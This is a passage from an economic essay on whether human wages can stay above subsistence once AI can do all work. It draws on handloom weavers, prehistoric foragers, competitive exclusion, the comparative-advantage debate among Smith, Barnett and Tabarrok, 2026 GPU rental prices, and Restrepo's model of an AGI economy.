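Critics reply that he underestimates how quickly AI workers can multiply. Raising a human worker takes about 20 years and several hundred thousand dollars, but a company can start another copy of an AI system in minutes. Suppose demand for translators doubles. If only humans can translate, their pay rises and stays up until enough new people have learned the languages. If an AI system can do the job, companies run more copies, and pay hardly rises above what a copy costs. The same would happen in each new occupation, so people could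 have a comparative advantage somewhere and still earn very little. Copies need chips and electricity, which take months or years to add, so the supply of AI workers is limited at any given moment, but it can still grow much faster than the supply of people.

### Handloom weavers

Unlike horses, the cotton weavers of early nineteenth-century Britain could look for other work and cut their living costs, and many stayed in the trade while their pay collapsed.

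Handloom weavers gained from machines at first. Spinning mills made yarn cheap and plentiful from the 1780s, but people still had to weave it by hand, so weavers earned good money and their numbers grew. The power loom then mechanised weaving. The estimates of weaver numbers below come from George Henry Wood's *The History of Wages in the Cotton Trade* (1910), and the loom counts come from Edward Baines's history of the industry (1835) and, for the later years, factory inspectors.

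| Year | Cotton handloom weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 212,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| 1829–30 | 240,000 | 55,500 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 100,000 |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 250,000 |
| 1860–61 | 10,000 | 400,000 |

Handloom weavers' pay fell long before their employment did. In Bolton, according to a series compiled in the 1830s, average weekly earnings fell from about 26s 8d in 1797–1804 to 14s 7d in 1811–18, 8s 9d in 1818–25 and 5s 6d in 1832–34. Food was cheaper by the end, but the wage still bought less than half as much. Robert Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2018) describes how a once prosperous trade ended up close to subsistence.

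Handloom weavers' earnings had already fallen by two thirds by 1818–25, when there were still many more hand looms than power looms. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and good wages had attracted many newcomers, including Irish migrants and, after 1815, discharged soldiers. Competition from these newcomers brought pay down first, and power looms then kept it from recovering.

Many weavers stayed because their alternatives were poor. The mills mostly hired women and teenagers to mind the power looms, and an older man who had woven all his life had few other skills. Working at home also let the whole family contribute. Duncan Bythell's *The Handloom Weavers* (1969) gives a less gloomy account of the trade as a whole, because younger weavers and weavers' children found other jobs in Lancashire's growing towns.

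The weavers also had little political power. Few of them could vote, and when they petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage, the Commons turned them down in 1808 and again in 1835.

Handweaving survives today where law or custom protects it. A British law of 1993 allows cloth to be sold as Harris Tweed only if islanders in the Outer Hebrides have woven it at home. India protects handweaving on a much larger scale, reserving some kinds of cloth for handloom weavers by law. Its handloom census of 2019–20 counted about 3.5 million handloom workers, but about two thirds of weaver households earned less than 5,000 rupees a month, then about $70. Weavers can therefore have a protected market and a valued role and still earn very little.

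### Foragers

Between about 9,000 and 6,000 years ago, farmers spread across Europe from what is now Turkey and met people who lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. DNA from old skeletons shows how much of each group's ancestry survived.

In some places the foragers almost disappeared. *Ancient Genomes Indicate Population Replacement in Early Neolithic Britain* (Selina Brace and colleagues, 2019) compared 6 people who lived in Britain before farming with 67 who lived there after it arrived, about 6,000 years ago. The farmers' ancestry came mostly from the Aegean region. They also had some forager ancestry, but nearly all of it came from foragers on the Continent rather than in Britain. *100 Ancient Genomes Show Repeated Population Turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Morten Allentoft and colleagues, 2024) found a similarly abrupt change in Denmark. About a thousand years later, newcomers with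 ancestry from the eastern steppe largely replaced the Danish farmers.

Elsewhere the foragers lasted longer. Mark Lipson and colleagues (2017) found that in Hungary, Germany and Spain the farmers' share of forager ancestry rose over the following millennia, so the two groups must have kept having children together. At the Blätterhöhle cave in western Germany, Ruth Bollongino and colleagues (2013) identified people of forager descent who, about 2,000 years after farmers had settled in the region, still lived largely on freshwater fish, which the farmers hardly ate.

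DNA shows who left descendants but not why. Farmers may have killed foragers, infected them, married them or had more children. The same land can feed many more farmers than foragers, so farmers could outnumber them even without violence.

Most remaining foraging peoples live where farming is difficult or a government protects their access to land, and few live on wild food alone. The Hadza of northern Tanzania number a little over a thousand, and only a few hundred get most of their food by foraging. Poor soil and tsetse flies, which carry a cattle disease, long kept farmers and herders away from much of their territory. In 2011 the government granted Hadza communities legal title to about 20,000 hectares. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, have kept their way of life by attacking visitors, and Indian law forbids outsiders from landing there.

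Legal rights have not always been enough to protect foragers. Botswana moved San people out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve in 1997 and 2002. The High Court ruled in 2006 that the later removals were unlawful, but the government did not restore services and resisted letting residents use a borehole until they won another case in 2011. Enforcement of the rulings depended on a government that the San had little power to influence.

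### Competitive exclusion and its exceptions

Ecologists use the term competitive exclusion for the principle that two species limited by the same resource cannot coexist indefinitely in a stable environment. The Russian biologist Georgy Gause demonstrated it in the 1930s with single-celled organisms called *Paramecium*. Two species each thrived alone on a diet of bacteria, but when he put them in the same tube, one died out within weeks.

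The ecologist David Tilman explained the mechanism by the lowest level of a resource at which each species can maintain its numbers. Suppose species A needs at least 2 units of food in each litre of water, and species B needs 5. A multiplies until it has reduced the food to 2 units per litre. By then B has starved, although A never attacked it. Clark's horses were in much the same position, because competition from engines drove the value of their work below the cost of their keep.

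Species can coexist if they depend on different things. A standard model gives the condition. If the environment can support K members of either species, the growth of species 1 is

r × N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + aN₂) / K)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each species, r is how fast species 1 grows when there is plenty of room, and a is how much one member of species 2 holds back species 1, compared with one of its own kind. Suppose species 2 has filled the environment, so N₂ equals K, and a few members of species 1 arrive. The bracket is then about 1 − a, so species 1 can grow only if a is less than 1. The same must hold the other way round. Each species must hold back its own kind more than it holds back the other, which usually means that they use different food or space. Gause found such a pair as well. One species fed on bacteria near the top of the tube and the other on yeast at the bottom,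 and both survived.

A changing environment can also prevent exclusion. Dozens of species of plankton live together on a few nutrients, and the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson suggested in 1961 that conditions change before any one species can displace the others.

The principle only partly applies to people and their successors. AI systems do not eat food or breathe air, so their needs overlap with ours less than the needs of two *Paramecium* species do. But they do need electricity and land, as ems would, and data centres already compete with households for power. The foragers' experience suggests that a refuge lasts only while others have no use for it, and better technology tends to make more places useful.

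Trade makes a bigger difference. One *Paramecium* gains nothing by leaving food for another, but a person can sell something to a successor and use the payment to buy resources they both need. This works as long as the payment covers the person's needs. If it doesn't, competition for energy and land can price people out, even if all trade is voluntary.

Property law can let people keep a resource even when others could use it more productively. A maize farmer might get more food from a hectare of Hadza land than a Hadza family does, but under Tanzanian law that doesn't entitle him to take it. Horses never owned the 93 million acres that fed them, so their owners could switch the land to other crops as soon as it paid.

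## Whether comparative advantage secures a living wage

Unlike horses, people can own land and buy food, but most depend on what an employer will pay. Economists who expect people to keep working after AGI often rely on comparative advantage. *What will remain for people to do* lists it first among three reasons some paid work would remain even if machines were better at every task. The principle is sound, but it determines only who does which work. How much the work pays depends mainly on the price of machines.

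### A worked example

Suppose a machine can make 100 units of good A or 20 of good B in an hour, and a person can make 1 of either. The machine is better at both. But it gives up 5 units of A for each unit of B it makes, while the person gives up only 1, so the person has a comparative advantage in B.

An hour of the person's work on B saves three minutes of machine time (1/20 of an hour), while an hour on A would save only 36 seconds. The machine's owner therefore gains by hiring the person to make B, as long as the hourly wage is less than the cost of three minutes of machine time. If machines rent for $40 an hour, that cost is $2, so nobody will pay the person more than $2 an hour.

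| Rent of a machine | Highest human wage | Pay for a ten-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 an hour | $200 an hour | $2,000 |
| $40 an hour | $2 an hour | $20 |
| $4 an hour | $0.20 an hour | $2 |

The person has work in every row. But if bare food and shelter cost $5 a day, ten hours' work at the wage in the bottom row doesn't pay for them. The wage drops below subsistence once machines rent for less than $10 an hour.

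The wage reaches its ceiling only if customers want more B than people can make, so that machines have to make some too. If people can make all the B that customers want, they compete with each other and the price falls. With machines at $40 an hour, the wage could fall as low as $0.40, where people would earn just as much making A.

Cheap machines also make goods cheap, which partly offsets the fall in wages. At a rent of $4, a unit of A costs 4 cents and a unit of B costs 20 cents, so an hour's wage at the ceiling buys one B or five As, just as it did when machines cost $40. If machine time were the only cost of everything people bought, workers would lose nothing. But food and housing also need land and energy, whose prices may stay high or rise.

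*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage also does not determine the number of jobs or who receives the gains. Poor people in poor countries already have a comparative advantage in something, and most of them work, yet UN agencies estimate that about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished.

### Smith's argument that compute will stay scarce

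The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people could do well even if AI became better than them at everything. He expects machines to stay expensive to rent because AI, unlike people, needs computing capacity. However fast companies build chips, that capacity is limited at any one time, so its owners have to choose what to use it for.

Smith illustrates this with a medical appointment. Suppose an hour of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200 in an hour. Using the compute for the appointment would give up $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, even though the AI is five times as productive at medicine. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies similar reasoning to radiologists. The compute needed to explain a diagnosis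 to a patient could be used to read thousands of other scans instead, so the radiologist still does the explaining.

On this argument, better AI can raise human pay. Suppose the machines in the example could make 200 units of A an hour instead of 100, and A still sold for $0.40. Each machine would then earn $80 an hour making A. Its speed at making B would be unchanged, so each unit of B would cost $4 of machine time, and the ceiling on the human wage would double. Smith adds that a very rich society could afford to pay people well. If income per head reached $10 million, he writes, rich people would not hesitate over a $300 haircut or a $2,000 doctor's appointment.

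A reader objected that compute would become cheap, as microchips and solar panels have. Smith replied that his argument would hold no matter how much compute there was. He argued that more AI makes society richer and richer people want more from AI, so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising.

This reply leaves out that a machine's rent depends on the least valuable job someone still uses one for. When firms have enough chips for all the engineering worth doing at $2,000, they move on to projects worth $1,500, then $900, and at some point it becomes profitable to have the AI see patients. Demand would have to grow faster than supply to prevent this, and demand for ordinary computing did not. People want vastly more calculation than they did in 1960, but the price of a calculation has fallen more than a millionfold.

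Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, describes the disagreement as a clash between two expectations economists normally hold. They expect extra workers to find new things to do, so that pay holds up as the workforce grows. They also expect manufacturers to make more of any product that sells for much more than it costs to make, until the price comes down. An AI worker does a worker's job but is made of chips, electricity and perhaps a robot body, so both expectations apply to it, and they can't both be right about its price. People who compete with it can earn a good living if it stays expensive, but their pay falls if its price does.

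Something would therefore have to stop manufacturers from making more chips. Smith suggests Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not changed much over time, so he infers that something other than energy makes compute expensive, and that extra energy cannot simply be turned into extra chips. But in *Conversation with Noah Smith*, he agreed with the software entrepreneur Steve Newman's suggestion that the world would still build more factories even if each one cost more, and could keep building the previous generation if the next became too expensive.

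By the end of their correspondence in March 2024, Smith and Newman agreed on much more than their blog posts suggested. People would still have plenty of work if a natural obstacle limited the supply of AI, or if governments limited it, for instance by capping the electricity that data centres may use. Failing that, governments could distribute the wealth, perhaps by nationalising natural resources and paying everyone a dividend, as Alaska does with oil money. Without any of these, a large part of the population could become destitute, though Smith noted that this would also require AI to replace the full range of human skills. Newman did not expect a serious natural limit to arise.

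When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had claimed only that well-paid work was possible. He now uses the argument to support laws that stop AI from taking too much of the land and energy people need, although perhaps not the hard cap on data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. The argument now depends on policy, which a government would have to keep in place while the owners of AI had more and more to gain from its repeal.

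### The price of AI work since 2024

Companies rent AI chips by the hour, and the rental rates give a rough market price for machine time. Most of the chips are Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs). The H100, H200 and B200 are successively newer models.

GPU rents rose sharply in 2026. In the spring, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40% as demand for AI coding tools surged. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, by the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), linked the shortage to outages at Anthropic and cancelled products at OpenAI, and cited a Bank of America forecast that demand would exceed supply through 2029. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cited figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that, between January and the autumn, rents rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Even the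 A100, a six-year-old chip, cost more to rent than it had in January.

Posted prices also rose. Gopal and Jayaprakash report in *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* that Nebius raised its GPU rates by 17% to 21% from 1 October, its second increase in three months. Its price for a B200 GPU went from $7.15 to $8.50 an hour, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The exact level of rents is uncertain because measures disagree. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October transaction price of $2.74 an hour for an H100 GPU, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53.

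Smith can fairly claim that compute has stayed scarce longer than many of his critics expected. But human workers compete with what a chip produces, and an hour of chip time produces more each year as engineers find ways to run equally capable models with less computing. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of matching a given score on a test of AI ability had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test.

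The two trends can pull human pay in opposite directions. Suppose the machine in the example becomes more expensive to rent, at $54 instead of $40, but its output of B rises from 20 to 200 units an hour. A unit of B then costs $0.27 of machine time, so the ceiling on the human wage falls from $2 to $0.27.

High rents also give companies a reason to build. Asianet Newsable reports that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centres. The 2026 shortage is good evidence that supply can lag behind demand for a year or more, which would matter a great deal to someone whose job was at risk then. But we can't infer much from it about rents after a decade of construction.

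### Barnett's argument from land and other fixed factors

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, supposes that AGI can replace people in all work and asks what happens as AI workers multiply. He makes the standard economic assumption that a worker earns about what one more worker would add to output.

A fixed factor such as land makes that addition shrink. Take an economy with 100 equal plots of land, where

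output = technology × √(workers × plots)

With 100 workers and technology at 1, output is 100. Half goes to the workers and half to the landowners. When AI workers join, output rises, but each worker has less land to work with.

| Workers, human and AI | Technology | Output | Pay per worker | Rent per plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 1 | 200 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 5.00 |
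| 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 50.00 |

In the third row, the economy is ten times as rich as at the start, and wages have fallen by 90%. A person who owns a plot is still five times better off, because rent has risen much more than wages have fallen. In the bottom row, technology has improved tenfold and wages are back to their starting level.

Barnett's own model also includes capital, such as factories and roads:

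Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Here Y is output, A is technology, L is labour including AI, K is capital and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1 and give the share of income that goes to each input. The wage is a × Y / L.

How far wages fall depends on whether capital keeps up with the workforce. Suppose labour's share of income is 0.6, capital's 0.3 and land's 0.1. If the workforce multiplies by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. If capital also multiplies by 100, they fall by only 37%, and doubling the level of technology, A, as well would leave them 26% higher than at the start. Even if labour and capital both grew a millionfold, wages would fall by 75%, which a fourfold improvement in technology would offset.

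In Barnett's model, land takes a long time to affect wages if its share of income is small. Wages would fall faster if capital and labour were poor substitutes for land, because land would then take a growing share of income as it became scarcer. The model's formula excludes this possibility by holding the shares constant.

In the short run, Barnett worries more about capital. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take extensive planning and a slow permit process. AI workers could therefore fill up the existing infrastructure long before anyone expanded it. But they could also help build infrastructure and do research, and he thinks faster innovation could plausibly keep wages stable or rising for many years after companies deployed AGI widely.

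He doesn't think innovation can do this forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. As technology approaches its physical limits, land and energy would again limit output per worker, as land did for most people before the Industrial Revolution.

Before industrialization, when wages fell below subsistence, people died, the workforce shrank and wages recovered. An AI worker needs only electricity and hardware, so if it can do a person's job for less than the cost of feeding a person, the human wage can stay below subsistence indefinitely. Barnett imagines AI owners converting land to run more computers until people can no longer afford food on their wages.

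Barnett puts the odds of wages falling below subsistence at one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. He did not derive these odds from the model, which has no dates, and he allowed for factors it omits, including laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer to hire people, and a period in which few would trust AI to manage or govern. He is broadly optimistic overall because people could have other income, though he does not rule out their losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

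The long-run argument is hard to fault if its premises are accepted, but "long run" may mean centuries. The danger before 2045 depends on AI workers multiplying faster than capital grows and technology improves, and Barnett himself thinks the outcome over that period could go either way.

### Tabarrok's case that labour will keep its value

In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, Tabarrok (2025) starts from the labour share, the fraction of output that goes to workers. He writes that it has been 50% to 60% for at least 200 years, even though machines took over almost every task people did in 1800. He attributes its decline since the 1990s to statistics that miss benefits such as employers' health insurance. Many economists think at least part of the decline is real, but the share has still stayed far above zero.

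He gives several reasons why automation did not drive it down. In farming and textiles, cheaper goods led people to buy more of them or to spend more on other things. Printing presses replaced copying by hand, and the number of authors rose sharply. Automation also encourages investment, which gives each worker better equipment. Electronic computers replaced the clerks who did sums by hand but made engineers and secretaries more productive. Finally, machines need people to build and supervise them, and inventors can profit by finding uses for workers whom other machines have left idle.

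None of this shows what happens to human pay when machines can do the new work too. If AI workers count as labour, labour receives half of output in every row of the table of plots above. But the share going to the 100 human workers falls from half of output in the first row to 0.5 per cent in the third.

Tabarrok's second argument addresses this more directly. Over the past three centuries, population growth, cities, transport and communications brought tens or hundreds of millions of extra people into each worker's labour market. Many of them were better than low-skilled workers at every job, yet low-skilled workers' incomes rose. He attributes this to comparative advantage, since brilliant people had more valuable work to do than work on an assembly line.

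The newcomers in that story were people, however. Their numbers grew slowly, they could not work for long at wages too low to cover food and housing, and they spent their pay on things that other people made. AI workers can multiply quickly and work for less than a person needs to live on, and they add to demand only through what their owners choose to spend.

In his follow-up post about horses, Tabarrok conceded that comparative advantage was not the main reason for past wage growth, which he now attributed to technology and capital growing faster than the workforce. He also wrote that higher wages are "not always and everywhere guaranteed". The two sides therefore agree that comparative advantage alone does not secure a living wage.

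His remaining disagreement with Barnett is about facts. He expects AI's abilities to be uneven enough that people complement it, and he expects investors to respond to a flood of AI workers by building more capital, which would bring wages back up. As the calculation with capital showed, wages recover well this way if land is a small part of the economy. The recovery also takes time, and someone whose wage stays below subsistence for five years needs another income in the meantime.

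### What it costs to employ a person

The worked example assumes that a person's B is as good as a machine's and that hiring the person costs nothing beyond the wage. Neither is likely, and lower quality or added hiring costs can leave the person with no job instead of a low-paid one.

Supervision reduces the wage an employer can afford to pay. When machines cost $40 an hour, a person's work saves the employer $2 an hour. If a machine spends 72 seconds of every hour instructing the person and checking the results, that costs $0.80 and leaves at most $1.20 for the wage. If the person also ruins $1.50 of materials an hour, the employer loses $0.30 an hour before paying any wage.

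Scarce machines do not solve this problem when the supervisor is a machine, because scarcity raises the cost of supervision along with the value of the person's work. At a machine rent of $4,000 an hour, each hour of the person's work saves three minutes of machine time, worth $200, and requires 72 seconds of supervision, which costs $80. If supervision took more than three minutes an hour, it would cost more than the work saved, and the person would be unemployable at any machine rent.

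Slow work is expensive in another way, because it ties up buildings and equipment. Suppose that making B requires a workshop that rents for $30 an hour. If a machine makes one unit in three minutes and a person takes an hour, the rent per unit is $1.50 for the machine and $30 for the person, so the person would be too expensive even if they worked for free.

Customers and employers also care about quality. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Newman says he would not want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and doubts that anyone would have a person drive a delivery van if AIs drove more safely. A reader replied that AI would be too expensive for such jobs because its owners would have it working on fusion power or curing diseases.

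In Smith's own example, that protection can disappear quickly. A patient gains $1,000 from an AI appointment and $200 from a human one. If the compute for the AI appointment is worth $2,000 elsewhere, the human doctor can charge up to $200. If its value elsewhere falls to $900, the AI appointment leaves the patient $100 better off, so the human can charge at most $100. At $800, 60% below the original $2,000, the human would have to work for nothing. Five mediocre diagnoses can't replace a good one, but five hours of slow bricklaying can replace one hour of fast bricklaying, so a bricklayer would lose less than the doctor.

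People also take time to retrain. Smith himself imagines AI taking over medicine and then, a decade later, becoming too valuable elsewhere to go on doing it. By then the medical schools would have closed. Newman thinks such rapid change would be normal in an economy that was building AIs as fast as it could, and that jobs might change before people could learn them.

The owner of a horse pays for its feed and can compare that expense with what the horse earns, but an employer pays only a wage to a worker, who must then pay market prices for food and housing. If AI owners will pay more for the land and energy that people need to live, those prices go up. Smith points to two cases in which markets directed resources away from local people. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and many historians think that growing cash crops worsened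 a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century.

The textbook case for trade depends on each side having its own land to fall back on. David Ricardo, who made comparative advantage famous in 1817, described England selling cloth to Portugal and buying wine. Each country kept its land, so if Portugal got a bad deal, it could stop trading and make its own cloth. As a country, it could not end up worse off than it would have been alone. Most people who compete with AI have no territory of their own, so the textbook case doesn't apply to them. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky making this point about Europeans and Native Americans. Europeans could have traded with Native Americans, but "their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on".

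### The seven-year-old nobody would hire

Byrnes compares people in a world of advanced AI to a moody seven-year-old today. No office or high-tech factory would hire the child, and most would probably pay to keep him out, because he would get in the way and break things. If he could legally start a company, it would never grow beyond a lemonade stand. The child has a comparative advantage in something, but those employers still wouldn't pay him for it.

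One reader replied that children of that age used to work. Farm families in the eighteenth century expected help from children as young as five, and modern seven-year-olds could stock shelves or do light cleaning. The reader argued that the law and public opinion keep them out of work, and that without those barriers most children in rich countries could earn more than $3 a day, the reader's figure for subsistence.

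Byrnes accepted part of this. He could imagine a seven-year-old being useful in a family sweet shop, but not in a modern jelly bean factory, where the machinery is complex and a small mistake is expensive. His reply suggests that people can find it harder to get work even if their abilities stay the same. Eighteenth-century employers arranged farm work around the people available, including children, but owners who could staff a factory entirely with AIs would have no reason to design it so that people could work there safely.

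The comparison is less convincing for people who do not need to work in someone else's factory. A customer at a lemonade stand only has to decide whether the lemonade is worth the price, and does not have to supervise the child or lend him equipment. Adults could likewise sell finished goods to AI owners, which would avoid most of the costs of employment. If successors wanted nothing from them, they could still trade with each other. Both options require land, tools and energy that the sellers own or can afford. A community with its own farmland and power supply could go on living roughly as it does today, but a city tenant who lost his job would have nowhere to produce goods for sale.

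## Models of an economy in which machines can do all work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also advises the AI company Anthropic, formalises the idea of a self-sufficient community. He assumes that machines can do every kind of work and proves that people's total wages would still be no lower than before the machines arrived, although labour's share of income would fall towards zero. This is the closest formal version of the niche claim, and its assumptions are clear enough to check one at a time.

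### Work done by people or by compute

Restrepo's economy produces output by doing many kinds of work, and either people or computers can do each kind:

amount done = human labour + compute ÷ α

In this model, α is the amount of compute that replaces one unit of human labour. It might be small for bookkeeping and large for surgery. AGI here means that α is finite for every kind of work, so enough compute could do any job. Using compute for a particular job may still not be worthwhile, because the same compute could do something more valuable.

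Compute here includes the energy and robots that physical work needs. Restrepo makes the same assumption about work that seems to need a human. He imagines an AI system that matches the world's best therapists, knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on seeing a person. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their comment on the chapter, reply that no amount of compute could replace an athlete, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. They don't think this weakens the model much, since the economy could grow without limit even if AI did only some kinds of work. It matters more for wages. The next section covers the economist Philip Trammell's work on goods that people value because a human provided them.

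The model's other two main assumptions are that total compute grows without limit and that production has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output.

### Why machines end up doing all bottleneck work

Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if output can keep growing only when that work also grows or becomes ever more valuable. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, research and national security. He calls work supplementary if its supply can stay fixed without holding back growth or pushing its price up too far. As examples, he suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

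He proves that machines eventually take part in every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose only people repair power lines. As compute grows, the rest of the economy expands while the number of repairs stays the same, so each repair becomes more valuable. At some point a repair is worth more than anything else the same compute could produce, and the owners of compute start using some of it for repairs.

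Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage, which seems to suggest that people and machines should each specialise. In Ricardo's example, he answers, only one of the two countries has to specialise. A country much larger than the other makes both goods and sets their relative price. Machines correspond to the larger country in an economy with abundant compute.

People can still do bottleneck work alongside the machines, but they earn only the value of the compute they save:

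wage = α × value of one unit of compute

They earn most in whichever of their possible jobs would take the most compute to replace.

Supplementary work can stay entirely human, but it pays less than this limit. If waiters cost more than the compute that could replace them, restaurants would use the compute. Waiters keep their jobs because there are enough of them to keep their pay below that cost. Restrepo says only that much of today's work may survive, and his model doesn't determine how much of it is supplementary. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, goes further and takes the model to mean that most jobs would survive.

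### Why wages rise and then stop

A small example shows what happens to pay. Suppose there are 100 people and two kinds of work, farming and building, and

output = √(farming × building)

It takes 1 unit of compute to replace a farmer and 4 units to replace a builder.

| Compute | Output | Wage per person | Value of a unit of compute | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | none in use | 100% |
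| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 3,600 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 39,600 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1% |

Without compute, 50 people farm and 50 build. By the second row, machines do all the farming and everyone builds. Further compute produces more food, which makes builders more valuable, and wages double. In the third row, a builder costs as much as the 4 units of compute that could do the job, so owners use some of any further compute for building. Output grows another fiftyfold by the last row, but wages don't change.

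Compute keeps its value in this model, so wages don't fall. With constant returns and nothing else scarce, each extra unit of compute adds as much to output as the one before. Noah Smith argued that compute would stay valuable no matter how abundant it became, and in Restrepo's model that follows from the assumptions. Barnett's argument from land and other fixed factors, described in the previous section, leads to the opposite result.

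The rise in pay also depends on machines needing more compute to replace a worker in one job than in the other. If replacing a builder took only 1 unit of compute, as replacing a farmer does, wages would stay at 0.50 however much compute there was. Making the machines twice as efficient at both jobs would not affect pay, because replacing a builder would then take half as much compute, but each unit would be worth twice as much.

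Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research. Technology then improves as compute grows, which makes all work more productive, including human work. Suppose compute grows by 20% a year and technology grows half as fast, because new ideas get harder to find. Output then grows by 30% a year. Restrepo's equation for output implies that the pay of people in production would grow by 10% a year, so they would get steadily richer while receiving a shrinking share of output.

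### How small labour's share could get

The model limits labour's share of income to

human compute ÷ (machine compute + human compute)

Human compute is the compute needed to replace everyone's work. Restrepo gauges its size from estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. At the high estimate, 8 billion people perform 8 × 10²⁷ operations per second. If machines performed 10²⁸, the combined total would be 1.8 × 10²⁸, and labour's share could be at most about 44%.

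| Machine compute (operations per second) | Highest labour share if a brain performs 10¹⁵ | Highest labour share if a brain performs 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 89% | 99.99% |
| 10²⁶ | 7% | 99% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.08% | 44% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.0008% | 0.8% |

The timing depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Restrepo, citing a 2023 source, puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹. It would have to double 13 times to match human compute at the low estimate and 23 times at the high one, a difference of ten years if it doubled every year. The estimate matters much less in the very long run. Restrepo cites a figure of 10⁵⁴ for the compute that might eventually exist, which would leave labour with practically nothing on either estimate.

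Restrepo's figure of 10¹⁸ is the computing power of a single human brain, but Lichtenberg's article gives it as the total for all human brains. If the article were right, labour's share could be at most 0.1% even with the computers of 2023.

The brain's computation is also only a rough guide to how much computation is needed to replace someone's work. An accountant's brain may perform 10¹⁸ operations per second, but a good program might do the accounts with far fewer. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. A comparable reduction in the compute needed to run the models would lower the limit on labour's share, perhaps by more than the gap between the two brain estimates.

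Workers can be well paid even when labour's share of income is small. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. In their analysis, labour's share can be so high, given the amount of capital per worker, that automation raises wages while lowering the share. They estimate that this is now the case in the United States and eleven other industrial countries.

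Labor's share matters more for influence. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of today's workers stopped working, but that in the AGI economy "we would not be missed". People whose work adds less than 1% of output cannot achieve much by striking. Most income would go to the owners of the compute, and a later section discusses whether ordinary people could keep part of it.

### The no-AGI zone

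Restrepo's proof that total wages cannot fall uses a thought experiment in which a representative 1% of workers move to a zone without AI and work as people did before. With constant returns to scale, they would produce 1% of what the old economy produced. The rest of the economy would lose what those workers had been adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages.

Competitive markets already arrange work to produce as much as possible, so moving workers into the zone cannot raise total output. The move would raise output if the workers could produce more in the zone than they earn outside it, so their wages outside must be at least as high as what they could produce in the zone.

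The farming and building example illustrates this. Ten people in a zone would split into five farmers and five builders and produce 5 units in total. Once wages have reached 1.00, the same ten people earn 10 units outside, so none of them would want to move to the zone, but the argument works even if nobody lives there.

The proof applies to total wages, so people with a particular skill can still lose. It also requires that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo points out that if production needs another scarce resource, the zone has to compete with the AI economy for it, and the argument fails.

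Leaving to farm in the old way can fail badly, as the previous section's example of 100 plots of land shows. Once AI had multiplied the workforce a hundredfold, a plot cost 5.00 to rent. Someone farming it in the old way would still produce 1 unit but would owe five times that in rent.

People who owned their plots would still gain. Restrepo argues more generally that even with scarce land, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise. He concludes that AGI could not make people collectively worse off because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This holds for humanity as a whole, but not for tenants, who don't own the land they use.

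Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would weaken the objection. Thompson and colleagues reply that materials such as rare earth minerals may still limit growth, because no amount of work can readily make more of them. They write that for the result to hold, AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

The economists Benzell and Fradkin have also questioned whether people could set up such a zone. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode on the chapter, they say that AI might use up the wood and other resources before people could get started. Investors might also put their money into robots instead of the equipment and training that make people productive. Fradkin called the argument that people could always break away "ridiculous".

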